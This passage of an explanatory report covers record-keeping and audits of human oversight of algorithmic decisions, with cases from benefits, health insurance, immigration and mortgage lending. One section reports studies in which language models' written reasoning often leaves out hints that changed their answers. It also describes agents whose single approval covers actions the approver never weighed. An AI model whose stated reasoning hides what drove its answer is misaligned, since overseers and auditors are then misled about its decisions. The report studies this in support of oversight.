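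At each step, Cobbe and colleagues ask for information that is accurate, proportionate, comprehensible and relevant to whoever will hold the organisation to account. These criteria are sensible but leave so much to judgement that two agencies could both claim to follow the framework and keep very different records.

### Language models and agents

Records are harder to design when the recommendation is a text. Suppose the agency replaces its label with half a page written by a language model about each claim, advising whether to check it. The record needs the whole text as displayed and, if the caseworker edits it, her final version. Ojewale and colleagues would also record the version of the prompt template (the standing instructions sent to the model with each claim), the settings that control how varied the model's answers are, and how the system looks up documents.

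Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so the same claim can produce two different texts, and perhaps two different recommendations. Running the model again won't reliably reproduce the original. If the caseworker can request new drafts, the record needs every draft she saw, because she could keep requesting them until one agreed with her.

*When Not to Automate* avoids the problem by keeping language models out of the scoring. They may only break a job into tasks before the scoring and write a justification after it, so two evaluators with the same inputs get the same result. The benefits agency could likewise let a conventional model set the label and use a language model only to draft letters.

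Many systems search a collection of documents and give the language model the passages they find. The record should include those passages, because the documents can change. If a summary used guidance about late payslips that the agency rewrote a week later, a reviewer without the old passage could wrongly conclude that the model had invented the rule. *ClinGuard* (2026), a framework for AI agents that coordinate medical care, includes fields for the source of each piece of evidence, its strength and whether it applies.

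Copying every passage and payslip into the record would spread private information. Fatouros, Makridis and colleagues (2026), in *An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations*, prefer to store references to sensitive evidence where feasible. A reference works only while the document it points to exists unchanged. The agency would therefore have to keep old versions of its guidance and give each payslip the same deletion date as the record that refers to it.

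An *agent* is an AI system that carries out steps itself, such as searching files, writing to an employer or starting a payment. James Alan Miller noted in TechTarget that agents can split work that people used to do visibly into many small automated steps. One approval may then cover actions that the approver never considered.

Suppose an agent handling claim 04417 proposes to accept the payslip, correct the earnings figure, start the payment and close an old query about the claimant's rent. The screen shows "Payslip resolves discrepancy. Approve?" and the caseworker clicks "yes". She decided on the payslip and the payment, but probably not on the rent query. If the record contains only her approval, she will appear to have decided on all four actions.

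The record should therefore list each action separately, with its exact details, whether it appeared on the screen, whether she could still stop or reverse it, and what the agent then did. Fatouros and colleagues give a similar example from a bank, in which an email that probably impersonates a client requests a transfer of €184,000. The entry lists the evidence, the agent's searches, its confidence of 0.71 and two recommended actions, holding the payment and drafting a notice to the regulator, both marked as reversible. A person reviews any action that has a high impact, has low confidence or can't be reversed.

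The benefits agency could adopt that rule and ask for a separate approval of any action it cannot undo. But Fatouros and colleagues have not validated their design in production, and staff might click through the extra approvals without careful review.

### Why stored reasoning does not prove the cause

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text may not show what caused the answer. An agency that files it as the reason for the recommendation may therefore record the wrong reason. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes between information in the prompt that affects the answer through the written reasoning and information that affects it directly. The logged text may be equally plausible in both cases.

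*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 multiple-choice questions with added hints, such as a suggestion that the user favoured a particular answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, Young checked whether the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint. The rate of acknowledgement ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% depending on the model. For hints about which answer the user favoured, it was 53.9% across all models. Earlier work cited in the paper found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

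At the benefits agency, a caseworker's note that "this one looks dodgy" could make a model more likely to recommend "check", yet the stored reasoning might mention only the earnings figures.

It also matters whether the agency stores the model's reasoning or only its answer. By a keyword count, the models acknowledged the hint in their reasoning in about 87.5% of cases, but in their answers to the user in only about 28.6%. These rates are rough, since the results differed by up to 12.9 percentage points when Young applied three methods of judging acknowledgement to the same 10,276 cases.

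*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports a different test, which checks whether a model's answer depends on each written step. In the general-purpose models among the 16 tested, fewer than 18% of the steps were necessary. OpenAI's o4-mini was an exception, with 74% to 88% of its steps necessary on five of six tasks.

The agency cannot tell from test questions how often a model's reasoning about benefit claims would mislead, and newer models may behave differently. But the tests do show that a fluent explanation is not proof of how a model reached its answer. In a scheme like the one in *When Not to Automate*, the language model writes its justification after the scoring, so the justification cannot have caused the score.

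The agency should keep the model's reasoning if the caseworker saw it, since it may have influenced her. It should go under "explanation shown", because "reason" is for the caseworker's own grounds. To find out whether the "dodgy" note changed the model's recommendation, an auditor would have to run the claim many times with and without the note and compare the results. The auditor would need the stored inputs, the prompt and access to the same version of the model. The agency should secure that access in its contract before the supplier retires the version.

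### How much to capture

Full records would take up little storage for an agency of this size. Solozobov estimates 200 to 500 bytes for a minimal record and 5 to 20 kilobytes for a full one. Even at 20 kilobytes each, the 16,700 records the agency holds at any time would take up about 330 megabytes, not counting the payslips and letters. He did not measure these sizes, but the records would still be easy to store if they were ten times larger. Size matters more for systems that make thousands of decisions a second, where he would keep full records only for high-stakes or unusual cases.

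Staff time is more expensive. If each written reason takes a minute, writing 10,000 a year would take about 167 hours, and caseworkers would probably paste the same phrase into most of the routine payments. Written reasons for the 280 overrides alone would take less than five hours. But then caseworkers would have extra work only when they disagreed with the model, which would give them a small incentive to agree.

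A better rule would require a written reason for each of the 1,080 checks and for each of the 100 claims labelled "check" that caseworkers pay without checking. This would take about 20 hours a year. A caseworker who sees a "check" label would have to write a reason whatever she decides, while one who sees a "pay" label would still have to write one only if she disagrees. That difference is easier to justify, because disagreeing with a "pay" label means ordering a check, which delays somebody's money.

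The same 1,180 claims should have full records. The agency could delete the papers early for most claims it pays without checking, but in claim 04417 the payslip is the only contemporary evidence for the override. Including the 100 lenient overrides raises the number of full records held at one time from about 1,800 to about 1,970, which is a modest loss of privacy.

To protect the people concerned, Solozobov suggests storing a *hash* of personal values instead of the values themselves. A hash is a short code computed from data, and any change to the data almost certainly changes the code. An auditor can use it to confirm that a payslip is the one the caseworker saw, but cannot use it to recover the contents of a deleted payslip. A plain hash also gives little protection when there are few possible values. For example, an ordinary computer can try all 500,000 amounts from one penny to £5,000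 in about a second.

The agency can protect privacy further by limiting what people write in the record. For example, "Missed deadline for medical reasons, see document M-1" explains a decision without copying a diagnosis into a record that analysts will read. Cobbe and colleagues would also log who opens the records and what they do with them, although this creates another record about the agency's own staff.

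## Recording whether the person really decided

A signature on a decision does not prove that the signer considered it. The American health insurer Cigna uses a system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", to check whether the diagnosis on a bill is one that Cigna accepts for the test or treatment. If it is not, the claim goes to one of the company's doctors to be refused. In March 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported that, according to Cigna's internal records, its doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. When Cigna refused to pay for one patient's $350 blood test, the patient received a letter, signed by a doctor, stating that the test was not "medically necessary".

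At that speed, all 300,000 refusals would have taken about 100 hours. One doctor refused 121,000 claims in the two months, which would have taken about 40 hours. Former Cigna doctors said they signed in batches without opening patients' files, and one said 50 claims took 10 seconds. If so, the 1.2 seconds is an average over batches, and nobody spent even that long looking at any one claim.

The evidence that doctors skipped the review is fairly strong. It comes from the records, the anonymous doctors and Alan Muney, a former executive who helped build PxDx and said openly that no doctor or nurse reviewed these refusals. Cigna called the description "incorrect" and said the system speeds up payment for routine screenings, but declined to answer detailed questions about the numbers. In court it called the article "misleading and inflammatory", according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge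 gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*.

Appeals would have revealed few of the mistakes. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx refusal, so about 285,000 of the 300,000 refusals would have stood without review. The patient with the blood test did appeal. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, but an outside reviewer overturned it seven months after the test.

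Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. According to the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), a Cigna medical officer stated that every PxDx refusal produces its own letter, and that no such letters existed for three of the six named plaintiffs. These three suspected that Cigna often failed to disclose its use of PxDx, but they had no evidence to contradict her, and the judge dismissed their claims about PxDx. Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* notes that other insurers have also denied that an algorithm handled the disputed claims, and that patients struggle to prove otherwise.

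The judge let other plaintiffs proceed with claims of unfair competition and breach of fiduciary duty (the duty to act in plan members' interests), because Cigna's own rules required a doctor to assess medical need, as Courthouse News reported. In its reply to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied breaking the law and denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". A *Joint Stipulation* (2026) filed in August names two plaintiffs, Samantha Dababneh and Randall Rentsch. *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reports that the patients asked on 30 October 2026 to represent a class of 3 million people. The court has ruled on which claims may proceed but has not yet ruled on whether the doctors reviewed the cases.

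An organisation that wants better evidence than a signature can log how long each decision took and which documents the person opened. It can also ask the person for written reasons, ask for their judgement before showing them the recommendation, or plant test cases in which the recommendation is wrong.

### Time and documents opened

The benefits agency's software already records that the caseworker opened claim 04417 and its payslip at 9:06 and decided at 9:07. Such data cost almost nothing to collect, and they can prove that a caseworker did not review a claim, because she cannot have weighed a medical letter that she never opened or had open for only two seconds.

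The data cannot prove that she reviewed it. She may have left the letter on the screen while she answered the phone, whereas an experienced colleague may need only 30 seconds for a routine claim. If the agency set a minimum time, it would penalise the experienced colleague, and everyone else would learn to wait before clicking. An auditor will find out more by comparing the log with the claim. For example, when the screen gave "Earnings differ from employer's report" as the reason for a "check" label, the auditor can check whether the caseworker opened either the payslip or the employer's report.

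The log should also show how many claims a caseworker decided with a single click. Suppose a caseworker approves 50 claims together after ten minutes on the list. Software that divides the session evenly would record 12 seconds for each claim, and an auditor would see 50 short reviews, even though the caseworker may not have reviewed any of the claims. Giving all 50 entries the same batch number would prevent this mistake.

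Managers can also use this timing data to push staff to decide faster. Cigna sent its doctors a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared PxDx cases. A caseworker whose manager ranks her by speed has a reason to open fewer documents, so the agency should give the timing data to its auditors and keep it out of performance tables.

### Reasons for rejecting but not for accepting

Written reasons reveal more than timings do, but an organisation that asks for them only when staff disagree with the system will push staff towards agreeing. The UK Home Office's Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) tool recommends cases to immigration staff for action. According to Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment*, which draws on documents the campaign group obtained through freedom of information requests, officials have to give reasons for rejecting a recommendation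 but not for accepting one. They also have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance.

The Home Office gave its side to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's information rights regulator, which ruled on what the department had to disclose (*Decision notice*, 2024). The department said it encourages staff to reject unsuitable recommendations and sets no targets for accepting or rejecting them. It added that accepting a recommendation starts no action until a member of staff enters it in the main casework system. The ICO accepted this account and allowed the department to withhold parts of the user guides.

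The two sides also disagree about what IPIC is used for. Privacy International found references to bail conditions and deportations in the training materials, but the Home Office says the tool only suggests which case to work on next. Computer Weekly reported that the group later sent the ICO a 94-page complaint about IPIC and a second tool.

Encouragement to reject does not remove the extra work, which matters most when an official is unsure. Suppose she would give up *L* minutes to avoid a mistake, whether the mistake is a wrong acceptance or a wrong rejection. Writing a reason takes *c* minutes, and she puts the probability that the recommendation is wrong at *p*. Accepting then costs her *pL* on average, and rejecting costs (1 − *p*)*L* + *c*. Rejecting is cheaper only if

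*p* > ½ + *c* / 2*L*

If an official did not have to give a reason for rejecting a recommendation, she would reject any that was more likely wrong than right. Suppose writing the reason takes three minutes and she would give up ten minutes to avoid a mistake. She then rejects a recommendation only when she is more than 65% sure it is wrong. In an office with a backlog, she might give up only five minutes, and she would have to be more than 80% sure. If she would give up only three, she would never reject anything. Real officials do not calculate like this, and many would write the reason out of conscience. But the calculation shows why a form that is harmless in a quiet office can distort decisions in a busy one.

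The requirement also skews the record, because a supervisor can criticise the reasons given for a rejection but has none to criticise for an acceptance, even a careless one.

The benefits agency avoids most of this by requiring reasons for every claim labelled "check", whichever way the caseworker decides. It could also ask for a reason in a random 5% of the 8,820 claims that are labelled "pay" and that caseworkers pay. At a minute each, this would take about seven hours a year. The request should appear only after the caseworker has confirmed the payment, so that she cannot review only the claims that need a reason carefully.

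A caseworker can still decide in a second and write a plausible reason afterwards. One rough test is whether the reason includes anything the screen did not show. "Payslip received today shows £612" passes, because the caseworker had to open the payslip to write it. "Earnings differ from employer's report" only repeats the model's explanation, though sometimes there is nothing to add. The test does not work if a language model with access to the file drafts the reason, so the record should state who or what wrote the first draft.

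### A judgement entered before the recommendation

If a caseworker sees the AI's label first, the agency can't tell how she would have decided without it, and she may not know either. The agency can find out by hiding the label until she has entered a provisional view and the software has locked it. This entry distinguishes cases where she already agreed with the label from cases where she switched to it, which look identical in an ordinary record.

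| Her first view | Model's label | Final decision | Ordinary record | What the extra entry adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check | "Check" | Check | Agreement | She had already favoured a check |
| Pay | "Check" | Check | Agreement | She switched after seeing the label |
| Pay | "Check" | Pay | Lenient override | She kept her first view |
| Check | "Pay" | Pay | Agreement | She dropped a check after seeing the label |

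The order also affects the decision itself. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to identify findings in X-rays with an AI tool. In one workflow they saw the tool's findings from the start, and in the other they had to give a provisional answer first. Those who answered first took no longer over the task, but they agreed with the tool less often, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were less likely to want a colleague's second opinion. They also found the tool less useful.

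Answering first therefore made these radiologists more independent but not necessarily more accurate, because they were less likely to follow bad advice but also missed some good advice. The study was small, and its participants were specialists reading animal X-rays, so the benefits agency should not assume that its caseworkers would react the same way.

Later experiments had mixed results on whether it helps people to decide before seeing the AI's advice. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, had volunteers judge defendants in simulated criminal cases. Wrong advice from a supposed AI system made their judgements less accurate, particularly when they saw it before deciding for themselves. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, ran a randomised trial in which 70 clinicians worked through diagnostic cases.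 Clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85% on average, those who gave their own first scored 82%, and those with only conventional resources scored 75%. The difference between the first two groups was not statistically significant, but a trial of this size could easily have missed a modest one.

These results are consistent if the best order depends on how good the advice is. The volunteers in the simulated trials did worse when wrong advice came first, whereas the clinicians had an assistant that was usually worth following. An agency that does not yet know how often its model is wrong has a reason to ask for the person's view first, at least in a sample of cases. If caseworkers recorded their view first on 1,000 claims a year and each entry took two minutes, this would take about 33 hours. DWP goes further with its model for Universal Credit advances and never shows the employee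 the score.

Caseworkers can defeat the method by entering a placeholder as their first view. The model labels nine claims in ten "pay", so a caseworker who always entered "pay" would match the label 90% of the time without opening a file. Auditors should look at the claims labelled "check". If a caseworker's first view on those claims is always "pay" and her final decision is nearly always "check", she is probably just waiting for the label.

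### Test cases with wrong recommendations

Airports have a more direct way to find out whether people are paying attention. Without warning the officer, software inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag, a technique called threat image projection. After the officer responds or lets the bag pass, the screen reveals that the weapon was artificial. Because the software inserted the weapon, the airport knows the right answer to every test.

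The benefits agency could do the same with invented claims. Suppose it mixes 200 of them into the caseworkers' queues over a year. Each is labeled "pay" even though the file contains a plain contradiction, such as a payslip that doesn't match the claim form. The caseworkers order a check on 124 of the 200, a catch rate of 62%.

Another 200 tests would give a somewhat different figure. The standard error of the rate is √(0.62 × 0.38 / 200), or about 3.4 percentage points, and 1.96 standard errors on either side give a 95% confidence interval of about 55% to 69%. Even at 69%, caseworkers would miss about three plain contradictions in ten.

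The calculation treats the 200 results as independent, but they are not quite, because each of the 40 caseworkers handled five. If a few careless caseworkers account for most of the misses, the true uncertainty is greater. The figures are also useless for judging individuals. For a caseworker who caught three of five, a method suited to small samples gives an interval of about 23% to 88%.

A catch rate also has to be compared with how often caseworkers order checks on real claims, because a caseworker who ordered a check on every claim would catch all 200. The agency's caseworkers order checks on 180 of 9,000 real claims with a "pay" label, or 2%. The 62% catch rate is much higher, which is good evidence that they usually notice contradictions.

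How far the result applies to real errors depends on how closely the tests resemble them. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that a reviewer's success depends partly on how detectable an error is. If the model's errors tend to leave no visible contradiction, reviewers may catch far fewer than 62% of them. The agency can reduce this problem by basing its invented claims on mistakes that appeals and completed checks have already exposed.

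The frequency of the tests also matters. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in artificial images resembling baggage scans. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. An agency that tests too often will therefore keep its staff unusually alert and overestimate how well they do when errors are rare. The extra alertness is useful, but it will last only as long as the tests do.

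The agency should never put a false label on a real claim. A false "check" could delay money the claimant needs for rent, and a false "pay" could lead to an overpayment the claimant later has to return. The danger is greater in a hospital, where a planted recommendation could affect a patient's treatment before anyone withdrew it. Hospitals should therefore run their tests on old or invented cases outside the live record. Airports can use real bags because the officer is told at once and can examine the bag again.

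The remaining risks are manageable if the claimants are invented. The software should block any payment on a test claim and reveal the test as soon as the caseworker decides, before she writes to the invented employer. A marker hidden from caseworkers should keep test claims out of the agency's totals. The 200 tests add 2% to the workload, so real claimants may wait slightly longer.

The agency should tell staff that it runs tests, but not which claims are tests. Secret tests would resemble entrapment, and caseworkers who found out about them might distrust the whole system. But a caseworker who knows about the tests may mistake a real discrepancy for one and not take it seriously. The agency should tell caseworkers to handle every claim as real, and it should use their test results for training, not discipline.

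### Do oversight rules do more harm than good?

Even if the agency learned that its caseworkers miss more than a third of plain errors, it could still comply with most rules on human oversight, because they require only that a person be able to intervene. The policy scholar Ben Green criticizes such rules in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), a study of 41 policies.

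Green examines policies that let a government use a risky algorithm for important decisions as long as a person can correct it. Experiments suggest that people are bad at this task. They follow wrong advice, reject good advice and often cannot tell one from the other. Green concludes that the person then protects nobody, yet her presence lends legitimacy to an algorithm she cannot in fact correct. The agency can avoid asking whether the algorithm should make such recommendations at all, and the caseworker may be blamed when something goes wrong.

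He would require the agency to justify using an algorithm for that decision, and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, before introducing it. The public would then have a chance to review and approve the plan.

Recent evidence supports his premise about people. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases along with recommendations from a language model. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored about 73%, against 85% for the others, although all of them had received 20 hours of training in using AI. A useful system would be wrong far less than half the time, and a written case is easier to set aside than a sick patient, but the result suggests that training alone is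 not enough.

Reliance may also grow with use. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026), an opinion article based partly on Spatola's own experiments, reports that people relied more over time on systems that gave them direct answers than on systems that helped them think. When the system later went wrong, they were worse at noticing even obvious errors. The article gives no figures, so readers cannot judge the size of the effect. If it is substantial, an agency that tests its caseworkers only in the first month will get better results than it would later.

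Spatola blames poor oversight on working conditions that an organisation can change, such as time pressure, productivity targets and explanations that take too long to check. Gaube and colleagues also accept that oversight fails easily, and that a bad arrangement can create an illusion of control by giving people responsibility without the power to prevent harm. They propose adding further layers of oversight. Besides the person who reviews single cases, someone should watch for patterns across many cases and be able to have the system retrained, and someone else should enforce the legal rules. They would judge the whole arrangement by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe.

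The behavior of child-welfare staff in Allegheny County supports this view. They often did not follow wrong scores, and they had family records to check the scores against. A caseworker with a payslip can also check a score against the facts, but one who sees only a fraud score of 0.74 cannot correct it, however careful she is.

Another reply is that removing the person could make matters worse. An agency that no longer had to employ a reviewer might fully automate the decision instead of giving up the algorithm, and claimants would then lose even the 100 lenient overrides a year. Green's proposal partly addresses this by requiring agencies to justify the algorithm first.

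Neither reply justifies a rule that reviewers can satisfy without achieving anything. Whether people can correct a system is an empirical question, and the answer differs between offices. A rule that doesn't require evidence of this approves good and bad offices alike. Regular test cases would supply much of the evidence that Green wants.

### What a low override rate proves

The benefits agency's caseworkers override 2.8% of the model's labels. This rate doesn't show that they are rubber-stamping, as a critic may claim, or that the model is accurate, as the agency may claim. If the model were right 97% of the time, perfect reviewers would override about 3% of its labels, but reviewers who approved nearly everything could produce the same rate with a much worse model.

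A low override rate limits how many mistakes the caseworkers can have corrected. With 280 overrides, they corrected at most 280 wrong labels. If the agency then rechecks a random sample of claims and estimates that the model mislabelled 500 in the year, then by that estimate at least 220 wrong labels went uncorrected, and more if some of the overrides were themselves mistakes.

Test cases allow a rough estimate of missed errors even without a recheck. If all 180 harsher overrides corrected genuine errors, and caseworkers catch 62% of such errors, the model wrongly labelled about 290 claims "pay" and about 110 of them went through. The ends of the confidence interval give a range of about 80 to 145 that went through. The estimate depends on real errors being as easy to spot as the planted ones, but they are probably harder.

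A high override rate would not show that the caseworkers were deciding well either. They might be rejecting good recommendations, or overriding the model more readily for some groups of claimants than for others.

To show convincingly that staff were rubber-stamping, an auditor would need a low override rate, evidence that the model is often wrong, and signs that staff did not look, such as unopened files, batch approvals or missed test cases. If staff did open the files and caught most of the test cases, the low rate would more likely mean that the model was seldom wrong.

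## Turning records into measures of performance

The benefits agency's agreement rate of 97.2% mostly reflects the mix of labels, because staff who paid every claim unopened would still reach 90%.

Separate override rates for the two labels are more informative. Caseworkers overrode 10% of the "check" labels and 2% of the "pay" labels, so they were five times as likely to override a "check" label, even though there were more of the harsher overrides, from "pay" to "check". To find out whether caseworkers were right to override "check" labels, the agency needs outcomes, which it has for only some claims.

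### Claims without an outcome

When caseworkers check a claim, they find out whether it contains an error, meaning a mistake or false statement that would change the payment. Over the year they found errors in 270 of the 900 claims they checked on the model's advice (30%) and in 72 of the 180 they added themselves (40%).

These percentages do not show that caseworkers choose better than the model. They picked out 180 claims that struck them as especially suspicious, while the model flagged 1,000, and its 180 highest-scoring claims might have done just as well. A bigger difficulty is that neither figure covers the 8,920 claims that nobody checked. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, describe this as the *selective labels problem*: the people who make the decisions also determine which outcomes anyone can observe. ("Labels" here means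 outcomes, not the model's recommendations.)

An agency that counted unchecked claims as correct would conclude that all 100 lenient overrides were right and that its staff had caught every error. If every unchecked claim instead contained an error, staff would have caught 342 of 9,262 errors, or less than 4%. The case records are compatible with both extremes. Appeals would not narrow the range much, because a claimant who was overpaid has little reason to appeal.

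### Auditing the unchecked claims

The agency can fill most of the gap by auditing claims after it has paid them. Suppose it audits all 100 lenient overrides and finds 15 errors. It also audits a random sample of 441 of the other 8,820 unchecked claims, or one in 20, and finds nine errors. Each claim in the sample stands for 20, so the agency estimates that the 8,820 contain about 180 errors.

| Label and decision | Claims | Errors | How the agency knows |
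|---|---|---|---|
| "Check", checked | 900 | 270 | Completed checks |
| "Check", paid unchecked | 100 | 15 | Audit of all 100 |
| "Pay", checked | 180 | 72 | Completed checks |
| "Pay", paid unchecked | 8,820 | About 180 (95 to 338) | Audit of 441 |
| Total | 10,000 | About 537 (452 to 695) | |

The figures in brackets are 95% confidence intervals. With so few errors in the sample, the simple formula used earlier for the test cases is unreliable, and the Wilson interval works better. For a proportion *p* in a sample of *n*, with *z* = 1.96, it runs between

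(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Nine errors in 441 claims give an interval of 1.08% to 3.83% for the error rate, or 95 to 338 of the 8,820 claims. The interval is wide because the audit found only nine errors. If the agency audited four times as many claims and found errors at the same rate, the interval would narrow to about 130 to 248 claims, but that would take 1,764 audits, more than the 1,080 checks its staff already do. The agency could save effort by auditing a larger share of the claims that scored just below the threshold, where errors are probably more common, and giving each of those claims a smaller weight in the estimate.

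Software should draw the sample, because a manager might avoid the awkward files. The auditor should not see the label or the caseworker's notes, since someone who knows a colleague was suspicious may look harder. The same bias could affect the 40% figure, because a caseworker may search a file more thoroughly when she ordered the check on a hunch than when the model flagged the claim. A second employee could test for this by rechecking some claims from each group.

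DWP lacks such random checks, so it could not fill in the last row of a table like this for its Universal Credit advances.

### The model alone and the model with staff

If the agency had followed every label, it would have checked 1,000 claims and caught 285 errors. Caseworkers skipped 100 of those checks, so they caught 270 of the 285 errors and missed 15. They also added 180 checks, which found another 72 errors. With these overrides, the agency checked 1,080 claims and caught 342 errors, which is 80 more checks and 57 more errors caught.

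| Measure | Formula | Model alone | Model with staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yield, or precision | Errors caught ÷ claims checked | 28.5% | 31.7% |
| Catch rate, or recall | Errors caught ÷ all errors | 53% (41–63%) | 64% (49–76%) |
| Needless-check rate | Correct claims checked ÷ all correct claims | 7.6% | 7.8% |
| Errors among paid claims | Errors paid ÷ claims paid unchecked | 2.8% (1.9–4.6%) | 2.2% (1.2–4.0%) |
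| Accuracy | (Errors checked + correct claims paid) ÷ all claims | 90.3% (88.8–91.2%) | 90.7% (89.1–91.5%) |

The audit's wide interval does not affect the gain of 57. The agency would have paid the 8,820 claims under either arrangement, so both miss the same errors among them, whether there are 95 or 338. The catch rate with staff is 1.2 times the rate without them whatever that number is, because the same number is in both denominators. The overlap between the two rates' intervals therefore does not mean that staff made no clear difference.

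The agency cannot claim that it catches two-thirds of errors overall, because the interval for the true share extends down to just under half. The gain will also vary from year to year. Even if next year's claims resembled this year's, chance alone would move it from 57 to anywhere between about 42 and 72.

Accuracy is the least useful measure in the table. Most claims contain no error, so an agency that checked nothing would be "accurate" on about 94.6% of them. This is higher than the accuracy of either arrangement, even though the agency would find none of the errors.

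The share of overrides that proved right can also mislead. Caseworkers had good grounds for the 180 harsher overrides, because the checks they ordered found errors more often than the checks the model had recommended. But 108 of the 180 found no error, so the share alone makes their record look poor.

Staff may have caught more errors partly because they ordered more checks. To compare them on equal numbers, the agency could lower the threshold so that the model also flagged 1,080 claims. If the scores are any good, the 80 extra claims would contain errors no more often than the 1,000 scored above them. They would therefore add at most about 23 errors, for a total of about 308, when the model would need 57 more to match the staff. The case records contain the scores, so the agency can identify those 80 claims and audit any that nobody has checked.

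But staff also delayed 23 more correct claims than the model alone would have. Their involvement was worthwhile unless a needless delay is more than about two and a half times as bad as a missed error. How to weigh the two is a value judgement, and a claimant facing eviction might reasonably disagree with the agency about it.

Based on the audit, the model wrongly labelled about 252 claims "pay", and staff caught 72 of them, or 29%. Even the top of the interval, 43%, is well below the 62% of planted test errors that they caught. Real errors were evidently much harder to spot, so the agency should not present the test result as the rate at which its staff correct the model.

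### Nine million mortgage applications

The agency can audit a claim it paid without checking, because any error was already there when it paid. A bank that refuses a mortgage cannot find out later whether the applicant would have repaid it, but its records can still show whether it treated similar applicants alike, because that comparison doesn't depend on knowing who would have repaid.

American mortgage lending is by far the largest example. Under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA), most lenders must report the applications they receive, with the applicant's race and ethnicity and the decision. Since 2018, they have also had to report the result of any automated underwriting system they used, although small lenders are exempt. The main systems come from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-controlled mortgage companies, and from the Federal Housing Administration, which insures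 loans. These systems assess factors such as credit history, debts and savings, and are not allowed to consider race or neighbourhood. An underwriter at the lender then decides, and may depart from the recommendation in either direction.

Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024), in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, analysed nearly 9 million of these records from 2018 and 2019. Lenders refused about 18% of Black applicants and 8% of White applicants, a gap of about 9 percentage points before rounding. The researchers then used regressions to compare increasingly similar applicants.

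| Applicants compared | Black–White gap in refusals | Hispanic–White gap |
|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 9 points | 3.1 points |
| Those with the same automated recommendation | 4.3 points | 2 points |
| Those also similar in credit score, debts, loan size and other recorded factors | 2 points | 1 point |

More than half of the Black–White gap disappears in the second row because the software recommended refusing Black applicants more often. Part of the remainder disappears in the third row because many lenders set tougher standards than the software does, and Black applicants met those standards less often.

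The last 2 points came from overrides in both directions, a pattern that a single override rate would have hidden. Lenders were more likely to refuse a minority applicant whom the software had approved, and more likely to approve a White applicant whom it had not approved.

The researchers argue that even the 2-point gap overstates unequal treatment, because lenders see information in the file that the HMDA data leave out, such as cash reserves. Among applicants who looked alike in the data, the software was still 1.5 points less likely to recommend Black applicants for approval. Since the software cannot consider race, it must have been responding to other differences.

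The researchers also measured how strict each of the 100 largest lenders was with White applicants. Stricter lenders had larger unexplained Black–White gaps (a correlation of 0.63), and the most lenient had almost none. Among the lenders that could be matched to repayment data, the stricter ones had fewer seriously late loans. This fits the researchers' explanation that strict standards applied uniformly account for at least part of the gap, but it doesn't prove it, because lenders that were both strict and biased could produce much the same correlation.

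The conclusion became more careful over time. In the first version, Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2022) called the role of differential treatment in recent years "limited". In the *Journal of Finance*, Bhutta and colleagues (2025) call it more limited than previous research suggests. They are mainly comparing it with a well-known study of the early 1990s, which found an unexplained gap of about 8 points. The later wording is easier to defend because a gap of 2 points may still matter to the people refused.

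The study also defines discrimination narrowly, as treating similar applicants differently because of race, so a uniform rule that excludes more Black applicants for no good reason would not count. The researchers doubt that all the stricter standards are justified when the government bears most of the credit risk. They also take the recorded facts largely as given, but a loan officer who helps one applicant find a missing payslip and doesn't help another has influenced the record before anyone analyses it. Lenders often attributed the unexplained refusals to incomplete applications or trouble verifying information, and the researchers found survey evidence that minority borrowers received poorer service.

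In *When Mortgage Data Can't Prove Discriminatory Lending*, Cornerstone Research consultants Chernin, Oka and Oswald (2025) make the more general criticism that the study's statistical model explains only 39.8% of the variation in lenders' decisions. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because a missing factor distorts the gap only if it also differs by race. But they sensibly recommend using statistics to identify where to look and then reading a sample of individual files, as American bank examiners' guidelines already advise. They also describe a lawsuit against Wells Fargo in which a court refused to certify a class in August 2025. The plaintiffs had shown a disparity in refusals but had no class-wide evidence that the bank had caused it.

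### Will the mortgage data continue?

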